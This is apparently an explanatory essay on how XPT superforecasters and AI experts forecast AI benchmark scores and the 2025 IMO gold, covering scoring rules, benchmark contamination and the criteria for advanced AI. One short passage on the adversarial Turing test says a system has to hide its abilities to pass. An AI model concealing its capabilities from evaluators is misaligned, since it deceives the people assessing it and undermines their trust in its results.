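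### What the three benchmarks test

MATH takes its problems from competitions for strong high-school students, and a model has to produce each answer itself rather than choose from a list. Ajeya Cotra and Kelsey Piper (2023) report in *Language models surprised us* that the best model solved about 7% of the problems when researchers introduced the test in January 2021. By the end of June 2022, the best score was 50%.

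The test had a reputation for being very hard. Its creators tried it on computer science students, who scored between 40% and 90%. But Matthew Barnett, commenting on the review, pointed out that the students had one hour for 20 problems and had to do the arithmetic by hand. After looking through the dataset, he thought many of the problems, perhaps most, only required putting numbers into a standard method.

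MMLU's questions range from high-school to postgraduate level and come from sources such as practice papers for university entrance exams. Random guessing scores about 25%. GPT-3 scored 44% in 2020, and the best model had reached 68% by June 2022. The review, first published on the blog Planned Obsolescence, puts expert level at 89.8%, the score of someone who matched the top 5% of exam-takers in every subject.

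QuALITY's questions are also multiple-choice, and its passages are thousands of words long. Metaculus forecasters expected a best score of 78.9 on the harder questions by January 2025, in response to *What will be the best non-human SAT-style score on the hard subset*. SAT-style scoring subtracts a fraction of a point for each wrong answer, so guessing gains nothing on average.

### What the groups expected by the end of 2024

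The AI experts' median forecast for MATH was 80%, and their 95th percentile was 95% (Steinhardt, *AI forecasting two years in*, 2023). Jacob Steinhardt is a machine-learning professor at Berkeley whose research group produced the MATH dataset.

The superforecasters expected a lower score than the experts did. The experts' 95th percentile was 15 points above their median. Steinhardt's comparison shows that the superforecasters' 95th percentile was lower than the experts' but further above their own median, so that median must have been below 80%.

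Barnett's *AI performance on MATH dataset before 2025* (2021), a question on Metaculus, resolved at 94.8%. OpenAI had reported that score in September 2024 for o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. The score almost exactly matched the AI experts' 95th-percentile forecast.

GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU in March 2023, less than five months after XPT forecasting closed. The best score can only rise, so the record at the end of 2024 was at least that high. One XPT participant wrote in a comment on Steinhardt's article that they had skipped the MMLU question because they already knew GPT-4's result. A score about 18 points above the June 2022 record therefore existed while the other participants were still forecasting.

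By August 2023, the XPT forecasts already looked low. Steinhardt compared them with the Metaculus community's latest forecasts for the same tests. Each XPT group had given a 5% chance that a score would exceed its 95th percentile. Metaculus forecasters gave the MATH score a 25% chance of exceeding the superforecasters' 95th percentile and a 15% chance of exceeding the AI experts'. For MMLU, the chances were 50% and 30%. The Metaculus forecasters had the advantage of nearly a year's more news.

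### From percentiles to a probability

Percentile forecasts of a score don't directly give a probability for the result. The chance of exactly 94.8% is close to zero, so a useful probability must cover a range of scores. The most natural range is every score at least as high as the one reached. FRI's figures fit this reading, since the experts are very unlikely to have put 43.5% of their probability for QuALITY on a narrow band around the result.

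The AI experts' MATH forecast shows how the calculation works. Their median was 80% and their 95th percentile was 95%, so 45% of their probability lay between those two scores. If it was spread evenly, the calculation goes like this:

1. The result, 94.8%, is 14.8 points above the median, out of the 15 points between the median and the 95th percentile. That is 98.7% of the way.
2. The probability of a score below 94.8% is 50% + 0.987 × 45%, or about 94.4%.
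3. The probability of a score at least that high is the remaining 5.6%.

FRI's figure for the experts is much higher, at 21.4%, possibly because FRI averaged individual forecasts, whereas this example starts from the group's medians. If four experts gave the outcome 5% and a fifth gave it 87%, the average would be 21.4% but the median would be 5%. Alternatively, FRI may have used a lower score, since rules about calculators and training data can disqualify the highest one. On the straight line above, 21.4% corresponds to a score of about 89.5%.

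On this reading, a forecaster whose median exactly matches the result has given a 50% chance to a score at least that high. Over many questions, a well-calibrated forecaster's figures will average 50%. The experts' 43.5% for QuALITY was therefore close to a perfect median forecast. Their average of 24.6% and the superforecasters' average of 9.7% are both low, but they should be compared with 50% rather than 100%.

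Four misses in the same direction look worse than one, but how much worse depends on how closely the questions are related. These questions are related because the same advances in language models improve performance on all of them. If they were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of results this good on all four, and the domain experts' would imply about 1 in 500. If the four always rose and fell together, the chance of all four results would equal the chance of the least likely one, which is 2.3% for superforecasters and 8.6% for experts. The actual chance for each group is between these extremes. The experts in particular may have made a single moderately bad misjudgment that affected all four forecasts.

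### The Olympiad

Contestants at the Olympiad have two days to write full proofs for six problems, each worth seven points. AI achieved a gold-medal score in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this only a 2.3% chance, so most of them must have set even their 5th-percentile date for it later than that.

At least one person had publicly given higher odds before the tournament began. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* describes a bet on whether AI would win gold by 2025. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity, put the chance at 16%. His opponent gave a 4% chance that AI would solve the contest's hardest problem.

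Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?*, written shortly before the 2025 contest, noted that no AI system had yet reached a gold-medal score. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind then each announced that a model had solved the first five of the six problems. Five complete solutions earn 35 points out of 42, exactly the threshold for gold that year.

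OpenAI tested its model under the contestants' rules. According to the announcement in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, the model had two 4.5-hour sessions, with no tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* reports that a three-person team had started the project only a few months earlier. The most impressive part, according to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, is OpenAI's statement that it used general-purpose techniques and had not built the model for the Olympiad.

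A critic in the *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* discussion objected that OpenAI had not worked with the Olympiad's organisers on testing, so outsiders could not be sure the medal was legitimate. Olympiad coordinators graded and certified the solutions from Google DeepMind's model, so that objection does not apply to its result. FRI could have resolved the question on Google DeepMind's result alone.

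It is less clear that either result counts as winning a gold medal. The medals go to school students, and Scientific American calls the AI companies' golds unofficial. But if the question required an actual medal, it might never resolve, so it makes more sense to ask whether a system performed well enough to earn one. Metaculus's own Olympiad question does this, resolving when an AI system "competes well enough on an IMO test", according to the criteria quoted in *I bet USD500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*. FRI also accepted gold-level performance.

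A stricter standard would require formal proofs, which a computer can check line by line. The proofs of July 2025 were informal, and people marked them. Human contestants also write informal proofs for people to mark, so the same treatment is appropriate for a question about an Olympiad medal. Human markers can make mistakes or be lenient, which matters more when a company arranges its own marking than when it submits its proofs to the official coordinators.

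Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* argues that the 2025 results showed only incremental progress. The five problems the models solved were easy to medium by Olympiad standards. The sixth was so hard that only two others since 2000 had matched it on a scale devised by the Olympiad coach Evan Chen. AI systems could already solve problems like the first five, so the main advance was in reliability.

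Someone following AI closely in 2025 therefore had good reason not to be very surprised, especially as Google DeepMind had announced a silver-medal performance the year before. But this does not excuse the 2022 forecasts, because if gold was only a small step from what AI could do by early 2025, the forecasters had also underestimated progress in the years before. At the July 2026 Olympiad, several AI systems solved the sixth problem too and got a perfect 42 out of 42, according to *Hurtling through 2026*.

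### The contest that had already gone wrong

XPT participants had a recent warning from a forecasting contest that Steinhardt's group had launched in August 2021 on Hypermind, a platform where forecasters earn money for accuracy. They predicted the best scores on four benchmarks as of 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025, and each question had a $5,000 prize pool.

Forecasters predicted a score of 12.7% on MATH for June 2022 and considered a score above 20% extremely unlikely. The actual score was 50.3%. They predicted 57.1% on MMLU, and the best model scored about 68%. Both results were far into the tails of their forecasts.

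The other two benchmarks tested computer vision. Scores on recognising actions in videos rose somewhat faster than the forecasters had expected, while scores on classifying images altered to fool the model rose somewhat more slowly. The forecasters' big errors were about language models, and they did not underestimate progress in every area of AI.

Some of the error came from Hypermind's software, which limited how wide a range forecasters could give. But Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, the group of skilled forecasters, to predict the 2026 MATH score, and they used software without that limit. The score reached in June 2022 was already at about the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026.

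*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites the contest as evidence that both AI experts and superforecasters systematically underestimated progress. The evidence about experts is much weaker than the evidence about superforecasters. In 2021, Steinhardt had no recorded forecasts from a group of researchers and relied on informal conversations and his own reactions. He was surprised that the Hypermind forecasters expected a score as high as 52% on MATH by 2025, and he believed he was more optimistic about progress than most of his colleagues. AI passed 50% three years before that date.

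Almost all of the jump on MATH came from Google's Minerva model. Google published it on 29 June 2022, one day before the contest's deadline, and it raised the best published score from about 7% to 50%. XPT participants were just starting work then. In their initial forecasts, which most of them submitted around July, the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score would be above 55% at the end of 2024, about five points higher than Minerva's. Steinhardt thinks they had missed Minerva, perhaps because they ran out of time. The AI experts' early forecasts were much higher, possibly because the experts had heard about Minerva.

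The superforecasters raised their MATH forecasts substantially by October. One XPT participant cited Steinhardt's contest, comparing the 50.3% result with the 12.7% prediction, and wrote, "I take that as a warning to not underestimate future progress!" Although participants still didn't raise their forecasts enough, they changed them more readily here than in the arguments about AI risk, probably because a published score left little to dispute.

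### Why both groups were low

Part of the reason is that developers found new ways to get better answers from language models. Minerva's success came partly from having the model write out its reasoning step by step, and partly from sampling many solutions and choosing the most common answer. By June 2023, a version of GPT-4 trained on mathematics had raised the best eligible MATH score to 69.6%. Its developers had also trained it on its own correct step-by-step solutions to make its solutions easier to read, but Steinhardt thinks this probably improved accuracy too. The reinforcement learning used to train o1 then raised the score above 90%.

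XPT participants could not have known in 2022 how o1 would be trained, but they could have allowed for unforeseen advances. Steinhardt's experience shows how hard that is even for a specialist. In July 2022 he published forecasts for June 2023, along with a list of improvements that might raise the MATH score. He expected only some of them to happen, but nearly all did. He also overlooked an important improvement, that larger models would train on more data. He concluded, among other things, that forecasters should leave room for sources of progress they have not thought of.

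Benchmark scores also tend to rise steeply once they start to move. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, and a model has the same chance of getting each one right. If that chance is 80%, it will solve about 11% of such problems (0.8¹⁰). At 90% it will solve 35%, and at 99% it will solve 90%. Steady improvement on individual steps therefore produces a long period of low scores followed by a rapid climb. A forecaster who sees only the low scores will think the model is much further from success than it is.

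The MATH paper reported that accuracy was rising very slowly with model size and that, if the trend continued, substantial progress would need better algorithms. This was partly right, since step-by-step reasoning was an advance in method, but that advance arrived within 18 months of the paper. Benchmark scores had jumped quickly before. The best score on LAMBADA, an older test in which a model predicts the last word of a passage, had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year.

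Progress on MATH looks more regular when measured by the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. In January 2021, the best model got about 13 problems wrong for each one it got right. By June 2022, the best model got one right for each one wrong, a 13-fold improvement in 17 months. By the end of 2024, the best model got 18 right for each one wrong, an 18-fold improvement in 30 months. The AI experts' median forecast of 80%, or four right for each one wrong, implied only a fourfold improvement over those 30 months. Extending the earlier rate would have given a forecast of about 99%, which is too high but closer than 80%. The experts had reason to be wary of that rate because it depended on one paper, but their median implied a much sharper slowdown than the one that occurred.

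The groups' ranges were also too narrow. Steinhardt's July 2022 forecast for MATH in 2024 had a median of 80.7%, almost the same as the XPT experts' 80%, but his 95th percentile was 97.5%, compared with their 95%. With his figures, the earlier calculation gives a 12% chance of a score of 94.8% or more, about twice the chance implied by the experts' medians. He thinks his range was better because he had practised calibration, whereas most novices don't realise how wide a 95% interval has to be. His forecasts for June 2023 also did well, with the MATH result at his 41st percentile and the MMLU result at his 66th.

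Superforecasters had far more practice with probabilities than most AI researchers, so narrow ranges are a less convincing explanation for their errors. Their ranges on MATH were wider than the experts', but their median was lower. They seem mainly to have misjudged how fast AI was advancing.

Steinhardt's good results show that better forecasts were possible with what people knew in mid-2022, though two questions are a small sample. He also suggests two reasons why the XPT's experts did better than he would have expected from talking to researchers. People who volunteer to record forecasts may be unusually good at forecasting, and they probably think harder about a formal forecast with money attached than about a casual remark.

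Other forecasts from the period also underestimated AI progress. Cotra and Piper describe a mid-2022 AI Impacts survey in which machine-learning researchers expected AI to take years to write a high-school history essay or to outdo an expert at answering open-ended factual questions that anyone could look up. ChatGPT and GPT-4 could do such things within months. In the 2016 survey, researchers expected AI to write simple sorting programs in Python by about 2026, and it could by 2021. But they also overestimated progress in games and robotics. As in Steinhardt's contest, the large underestimates were about language and code.

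Later forecasters have a mixed record. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that many predictions of 2025 benchmark scores were close, but Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found mostly underestimates.

### Whether models had seen the questions

The forecasts may have been more accurate than they look, because the benchmark scores may be inflated. MATH and MMLU draw on contests and exams whose questions are often available online, and developers train language models on online text. A model trained on a question and its answer may reproduce the answer rather than work it out. Developers also have a financial incentive to report the highest score they can.

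Contest rules can exclude the strongest results. Steinhardt's contest did not allow models to train on the test questions. The researchers who scored 69.6% in 2023 had another result about ten points higher, but it did not count because they had trained that system on prohibited data. A later paper reported 84.3% for GPT-4 with a tool for running code. In the discussion of Steinhardt's article, someone who helped create the test argued that this result should not count either, because the human contestants had no calculators and a program can find some answers by trying every possibility.

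Such rules are less effective against accidental contamination, when copies of the questions get into the training data without the developer knowing. Some inflation on MATH and MMLU is therefore likely, but it would have to account for nearly 15 points of the final MATH score for the experts' median forecast to have been right. Forecasters could also have taken inflation into account, since anyone who expects developers to report exaggerated scores should forecast a higher reported score, even if they think the models' real ability will improve slowly.

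The Olympiad is the best evidence against contamination as the main explanation. Its problems are new each year, so the models could not have memorised the solutions to the 2025 paper from earlier training data, yet both groups had given this result the lowest probability. Before the contest, a commenter on *I bet USD500* predicted that any winning model would probably have seen the same questions or extremely similar ones. The models may well have trained on similar problems, but students also prepare for the Olympiad by working through past papers.

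## Accuracy across all 38 resolved questions

Domain experts gave each of the four AI results a higher probability than superforecasters did, but the two groups were almost equally accurate across all the XPT questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) published that finding in September 2025, after scoring 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The 38 questions covered biological and nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. In its summary, FRI gives results for four AI questions, about a tenth of the total scored, and mentions other indicators of AI progress without saying how many.

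### Overall scores

Comparing people who answered different questions requires adjusting for difficulty, because a participant who chose hard questions would otherwise look worse than an equally good one who chose easy ones. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (2023) describes the usual practice of applying a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score, adjusting for difficulty, and judging people over many questions to reduce the effect of luck. FRI's summary does not name its scoring rule, but it reports the gaps between scores in standard deviations.

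One way to standardise scores is question by question. Suppose penalties on a hard question average 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.10, and penalties on an easy question average 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.01. A forecaster with penalties of 0.20 and 0.03 is one standard deviation better than average on the hard question and one worse on the easy question, so her standardised score is average, even though her raw total of 0.23 is much better than the average total of 0.32. Standardising stops a few hard questions from deciding the ranking, but it also lets a tiny advantage on an easy question cancel a large advantage on a hard one.

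These are FRI's main comparisons. FRI gives the percentiles for the public, and the others assume that scores follow a bell curve:

| Comparison | Gap in standard deviations | Equivalent difference in rank |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Most and least accurate groups of XPT participants | 0.18 | 57th percentile against 50th |
| Median XPT participant and educated members of the public | 1.82 | 50th percentile against 3rd |
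| Median of participants' forecasts and an individual forecaster | about 1 | 84th percentile against 50th |

The gap of 0.18 is not statistically significant. If it were real, and both groups' scores were equally spread out, a random member of the better group would beat a random member of the worse group only about 55% of the time. The public's much lower scores show that knowledge or effort improved scores on these questions, so guessing does not explain the tie between the XPT groups.

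Individual forecasters nonetheless failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. FRI explains that many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly.

An algorithm that assumes no change tends to look better than it is on questions about unlikely events. Suppose an event has a 3% chance of happening. A forecaster who assigns it 3% has an expected Brier penalty of 0.0291, slightly better than the 0.03 for an algorithm that assigns it 0%. But if the event doesn't happen, as is likely, the algorithm's penalty is zero and the forecaster's is 0.0009. Over ten independent questions like this, there is a 74% chance (0.97¹⁰) that none of the events happens and the algorithm gets the lower penalty on all ten, even though the forecaster's probabilities were right. Losing to the algorithm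 on such questions is therefore weak evidence of poor judgment.

Assuming no change would have been very inaccurate on AI. On MATH, a no-change forecast would have been 44.5 points too low at the end of 2024, about three times as far off as the AI experts' median. Extending the trend would have worked better, but forecasters would have had to choose what kind of trend to extend. A straight line through the best scores of January 2021 and June 2022 reaches about 127% by the end of 2024, which is impossible.

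Taking the median forecast helped because individuals' errors partly cancel out. If the answer to a question is 40 and five people say 20, 30, 45, 60 and 70, their average error is 17, but their median is 5 away from the answer. FRI found weak evidence that medians beat the no-change algorithm and no evidence that they beat trend extrapolation.

Errors cancel only if some forecasts are too high and others too low. When nearly all of them are too low, as on MATH, the median is too low. The XPT's published dates for advanced AI are medians, so they should be less noisy than one person's guess, but they keep any bias the group shares.

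### Why the experts' lead on AI disappears

The overall comparison is between superforecasters and AI researchers on AI, climate specialists on climate and nuclear specialists on nuclear weapons. A tie between superforecasters and all these specialists combined is little evidence of how AI researchers in particular performed.

There are also too few AI questions to have much effect on the average. Suppose the AI experts beat the superforecasters by half a standard deviation on each of four AI questions, and the groups tied on the other 34. The experts' lead over all 38 would be 4 × 0.5 ÷ 38, or about 0.05 standard deviations. With ten AI questions, the lead would be about 0.13, still less than the 0.18 that FRI found between its most and least accurate groups. With four, superforecasters could cancel the lead by beating the experts by only 0.06 standard deviations on each of the other 34.

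They do seem to have done better on at least some of the rest. FRI highlights two questions about climate technology on which both groups expected too much:

| Outcome in 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Domain experts' median | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| CO₂ captured directly from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

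The superforecasters underestimated the price of hydrogen by 40%, and the experts underestimated it by 53%. The superforecasters predicted 32 times as much carbon capture as the industry achieved, and the experts predicted 60 times as much.

The superforecasters overestimated hydrogen and carbon capture, though by less than the specialists did, so they did not underestimate AI simply because they underestimate all new technology. One possible reason for the difference is that AI developers can raise a benchmark score with better software and more computation, whereas a hydrogen or carbon-capture company has to finance and build a plant. Two examples are not enough to establish this, but they give some reason to doubt that AI will transform the physical economy as quickly as it has improved at exams.

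The comparison also weakens the case that the AI experts did better because they understood their field better. In both fields, specialists expected faster progress than superforecasters did. The specialists were more accurate than superforecasters on AI, where progress was fast, and less accurate on hydrogen and carbon capture, where it was slow. The AI experts may still have had special insight, but a general tendency to expect fast progress in one's own field would have produced the same pattern.

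### How much better the experts were on AI

The experts gave the four AI outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters gave them 9.7%. The experts therefore assigned about 2.5 times as much probability to what happened, but this does not mean they were 2.5 times more accurate.

The same averages can produce a much smaller ratio. The superforecasters put 90.3% of their probability on outcomes that did not happen, and the experts put 75.4%. By that measure, the superforecasters' error was only 1.2 times the experts'. Neither ratio measures accuracy well, because both depend on a faulty scoring rule.

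Under this rule, a forecaster's score is the probability she gave to the correct outcome. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* uses it as an example of a scoring rule that is not proper. Suppose she thinks an event is 80% likely. Her expected score is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 if she reports 80%, but 0.80 if she reports 100%. Because the rule rewards exaggeration, a high score may reflect overconfidence as much as knowledge.

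Two common rules, the quadratic rule behind the Brier score and the logarithmic rule, avoid this problem. The logarithmic rule's penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the actual outcome. With base-2 logarithms, the penalty is 1 for a probability of 50%, 2 for 25%, and 1 more for each further halving.

For the Olympiad, the superforecasters' 2.3% gives a quadratic penalty of (1 − 0.023)², or about 0.95. The experts' 8.6% gives (1 − 0.086)², or about 0.84. Under the logarithmic rule the penalties are 5.44 and 3.54. Here are those results beside the averages for all four AI outcomes, treating each as an event that either happened or did not:

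| Penalty (lower is better) | Superforecasters | Domain experts (AI) | Experts' penalty lower by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Olympiad, quadratic | 0.95 | 0.84 | 12% |
| Olympiad, logarithmic | 5.44 | 3.54 | 35% |
| Four AI outcomes, quadratic | 0.82 | 0.58 | 29% |
| Four AI outcomes, logarithmic | 3.74 | 2.24 | 40% |

The experts did better under both rules, but on the Olympiad question their advantage was nearly three times as large under the logarithmic rule. The quadratic rule gives similar scores to the superforecasters' 2.3% and the experts' 8.6%, since both are far from 100%. Under the logarithmic rule, the difference in scores depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, which is 3.7.

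Which rule is more useful depends on what the forecasts are for. Someone deciding whether to bet everything on gold by 2025 would have decided against it with either forecast. But the difference between the two small probabilities would have mattered a great deal to an insurer, which would have charged almost four times as much for cover against the event if it believed the experts.

If no AI had won gold by July 2025, the superforecasters would have scored better, with a quadratic penalty of 0.0005 compared with 0.0074 for the experts. Under the quadratic rule, the experts' forecast was the better one to make in 2022 if the real chance of gold was above about 5.5%. Under the logarithmic rule, the threshold was about 4.8%. The choice of rule therefore has little effect on when the experts' forecast was better and mainly changes the size of its advantage.

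These calculations treat each group's probability as if a single forecaster had made it. They do not reproduce FRI's scores, which compare individuals, and they do not use the rest of the Olympiad forecasts. Under a rule that scored the whole range of years, a forecaster who had expected gold in 2050 would do worse than one who had expected it in 2028, even if both had given 2.3% to July 2025.

### Whether the experts' earlier dates deserve more weight

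The AI experts' better results raise the question of whether to prefer their median date for advanced AI, 2046, to the superforecasters' 2060.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* makes the general case for that kind of inference. It recommends frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, and says that knowing which types of forecaster best predict AI progress is key to weighting longer-range forecasts. Nobody can score forecasts for 2046 yet, so a reader who ignores short-range results can only choose between the groups by reputation.

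The link between the benchmarks and the date is also fairly direct. Two of the four tests for advanced AI are answering wide-ranging questions and interview-level programming. MMLU covers much of the same ground as the question-answering test, and progress on MATH depends on the kind of careful, many-step reasoning that programming needs. Consistent with their benchmark forecasts, the experts generally gave somewhat nearer dates than other participants for AI reaching certain capabilities, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. If the same belief about the pace of progress lay behind both their benchmark forecasts and their dates, evidence that supports the benchmark forecasts also supports the dates.

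Suppose a reader starts out favoring neither group's view of AI. If the four AI results were independent, they would be about 65 times as likely under the experts' probabilities as under the superforecasters', and the reader should end up about 98% confident in the experts' view. If the results were perfectly correlated, the ratio would be 3.7, and the reader should end up about 79% confident. The results are closely related, so the right level of confidence may be closer to 79%.

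She could then use that confidence to weight the two dates. Equal weights give 2053, a weight of 79% on the experts gives 2049, and 98% gives 2046. Averaging median dates is crude, but by this method even a reader who accepts the whole inference would move her date from 2053 by only four to seven years.

There are good reasons to accept only part of this inference. The AI experts' date comes from only nine people, who may not be the ones who predicted the benchmarks well. Experts from other fields gave similar dates. Skill at predicting MATH scores cannot explain the early dates that climate and nuclear specialists gave for advanced AI, since FRI's domain-expert figures for AI do not include them. Something else the experts had in common probably affected their dates.

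One obvious possible explanation is how the experts joined the tournament, which may have favoured people who already expected AI to advance quickly. Such people will appear accurate whenever AI does advance quickly, even if they can't predict whether progress will be fast or slow. To test whether the experts had insight or simply always expected fast progress, FRI would need several AI questions on which progress was disappointing, and would need to check whether the experts had lowered their forecasts for those questions beforehand.

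*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that in Jacob Steinhardt's forecasting contest, machine-learning researchers had improved their calibration by the second year, while superforecasters continued to underestimate benchmark progress. Steinhardt's second-year comparison used the XPT's own forecasts for MATH and MMLU, so counting it as a separate test would count the same answers twice.

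### Whether benchmarks stand in for the long run

Short-range questions are useful for judging long-range forecasts only if the two depend on the same things. Karger and colleagues warned when they designed the tournament that forecasters of existential risk have to work with "elusive proxies for long-run outcomes".

An analysis published by Open Philanthropy found that forecasters in an earlier Metaculus tournament on AI progress, which paid prizes, had underestimated progress on benchmarks, as the XPT's participants later did. They had overestimated growth in computation and in measures of research output, and to a lesser extent in economic indicators. The author noted that nobody else had thoroughly checked the results. If the results are right, whether the forecasters seem too cautious or too bold about AI in general depends on which of these proxies is used to judge them.

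The XPT's errors on computation went the other way, since its participants underestimated what developers would spend on the largest training run, so the two tournaments give no simple rule for correcting AI forecasts. The benchmark errors did go in the same direction in both, which makes the record more informative about the four-test date than about the closing survey's question on economic growth above 15% in a year. Growth that fast would require building factories, power stations and much else, so forecasting it is more like forecasting carbon capture than forecasting an exam score.

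A later survey tested the inference more directly by comparing how well people with different timelines predicted AI progress in 2025. Epoch AI found that respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later, whose slight lead was not statistically significant. If short timelines came from a better understanding of near-term progress, the first group should have done better. Two people can agree about next year's scores but disagree about whether those scores will lead to machines that do everyone's job, and then the scores can't be used to tell which of them is right.

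The groups in the XPT disagreed somewhat about the short run, giving different probabilities for the four results. They disagreed more about the long run, however, and Karger and colleagues reported that the participants most worried about AI did not stand out in their short-range forecasts. Since worried and unworried participants made roughly the same forecasts for 2024, the results give little reason to prefer either side's view of 2100.

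### Accuracy and beliefs about risk

To see whether short-range accuracy was related to long-range beliefs, FRI sorted all its participants into four equal groups by accuracy and compared the groups' median forecasts of the risks to humanity by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and each kind of risk forecast were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate participants were not consistently more or less worried than the rest.

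This is weaker evidence against the inference than it may seem. FRI compared accuracy with forecasts of risk, and a person can expect advanced AI early without expecting it to be dangerous. The accuracy scores also covered all 38 questions, including those on hydrogen prices and weapons, so a participant who was excellent on AI but mediocre on everything else would not stand out.

Luck also makes a real connection harder to detect. Suppose skill accounts for a quarter of the variation in accuracy scores and luck for the rest. A true correlation of 0.30 between skill and belief would then appear as about 0.15 (0.30 × √0.25). With 150 participants, a correlation has to reach about 0.16 to be statistically significant, so FRI could easily have missed a true correlation of that size. FRI concludes only that short-range accuracy provides limited evidence "so far" about whose long-range views are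 most credible.

Skill at predicting other people's forecasts is a doubtful guide to AI, because superforecasters and experts alike forecast too low on all four AI results. In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of its AI posts, a reader argued that the participants who were best at this had given the lowest estimates of AI risk.

A closer test would use only the AI questions. FRI has published the anonymised forecasts, so a researcher could score each participant on the four AI results and check whether the most accurate had given earlier dates for advanced AI. The researcher would need to compare participants within each group as well as across both, because if the more accurate superforecasters also gave earlier dates, the connection could not be due merely to how FRI recruited its experts. So few people answered the date question that only a strong connection would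 show up clearly.

The experts also underestimated AI progress, though by less than the superforecasters did, so their record gives only limited support for 2046 in particular. A reader who extends that record to advanced AI has a reason to choose a date earlier than 2046, and doesn't need to decide which group to trust. Faster progress than either group expected is evidence about AI itself, so a superforecaster who had given 2060 could also reasonably choose an earlier date.

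## The AI questions that resolve in 2030 and where they stand

The benchmark and Olympiad results tested forecasts two or three years ahead. The next round will test forecasts made eight years ahead. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* names five AI questions for 2030:

- the date of the first publicly known advanced AI
- whether Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists
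- US spending on computer research and development
- labour force participation in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries
- the share of US output that comes from software and information services

The questions on the largest training run and its cost also have 2030 resolution dates. FRI plans to compare forecasters' accuracy over five to eight years with their beliefs about long-run risk, as it did for the first 38 questions.

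None of the five questions appears to have an answer yet. The advanced AI question may not have one in 2030 either, because its answer is a date that could fall after 2030. If no system has passed by then, FRI can score only the probability that forecasters assigned to the years up to 2030.

### The four tests for advanced AI

To count, a system must be "trained, tested, and publicly known of", in the wording Hadshar reproduces. Someone therefore has to put one system through all four tests and publish the results, even if a developer already has a system that could pass.

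FRI's criteria overlap with Metaculus's question on strong AGI, which, according to the Longterm Wiki, combines a Turing test, robotics, MMLU and the APPS programming benchmark. FRI left out the robotics and added *Montezuma's Revenge*, which Metaculus uses in its question on weak AGI. Metaculus's strong AGI question requires an average of 90% on MMLU, with at least 75% in every subject, and 90% on the interview-level APPS problems at the first attempt, and FRI's pass marks are probably similar.

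The conversation test is the hardest to assess. *Does the Adversarial Turing Test Exist?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes a definition in which judges ask difficult questions that favour the human contestants and try "to successfully unmask the computer as an impostor". Under that definition a single success is enough, whereas the XPT question requires a system that passes reliably. The post reports that a search for further details of how to run such a test found none.

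AI has passed easier versions of the Turing test. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports that Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, credited OpenAI's GPT-4.5 with passing the weaker Turing test in Metaculus's weak AGI question. In the best-known experiment with that model, judges who talked to a person and to GPT-4.5 for five minutes picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time.

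A two-hour test is much harder for a machine to pass than a five-minute one. If a judge has a 5% chance of detecting the machine in any five-minute stretch, the machine has a 95% chance of going undetected for one stretch, but only a 29% chance of going undetected for all 24 stretches in two hours (0.95²⁴). Judges who are trying to expose the machine will also do better than judges who are just chatting.

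Developers have little reason to train for this. A system can fail by showing too much knowledge or answering too fast, so it has to hide its abilities to pass. Companies also generally train their assistants to disclose that they are machines. A model that could pass after some extra training might therefore fail as released.

A 2002 bet may prompt somebody to try. Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a machine would pass a Turing test by 2029, with three judges who each question every contestant for two hours. Manifold's *AGI When?*, a prediction market on a high-quality adversarial Turing test, suggests the bet's rules as possible criteria. When the market opened, Metaculus forecasters gave about an 88% chance that AI would pass Kurzweil and Kapor's test before 2030. The XPT superforecasters gave less than a 5% chance that AI would pass all four tests by then. They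 must have been far more doubtful about this one, unless they thought the other three were very hard.

AI has most clearly passed the test of answering questions across many fields. OpenAI's o1 scored above 90% on MMLU in 2024. If FRI adopted the requirement for 75% in every subject, it is a little less certain that AI has met it, because a faulty answer key on one exam could keep a system that knows the material below 75%.

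The programming question is nearly as clear, though the evidence is indirect. APPS has about 3,000 interview-level test problems, and a program solves one only if it passes every check. Leading developers seldom report APPS scores now because they use harder tests. In September 2025, OpenAI announced that its models had solved all 12 problems from that year's world finals of the main university programming contest, which are much harder than interview questions. A system that can do this should do very well on APPS, unless errors in the benchmark's checks lower its score. Anyone with access to a leading model could check this by running it on APPS.

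### Montezuma's Revenge

The difficulty of the Atari game depends on how much practice a system may have. At 60 frames a second, 100 hours of play is 21.6 million frames. Grace (2020), in *Atari early*, reported that DeepMind's Agent57 had beaten the human baseline on all 57 games in the usual Atari benchmark, including *Montezuma's Revenge*. But Agent57 specialised in Atari games and practised for billions of frames, at about 4,600 hours of play per billion.

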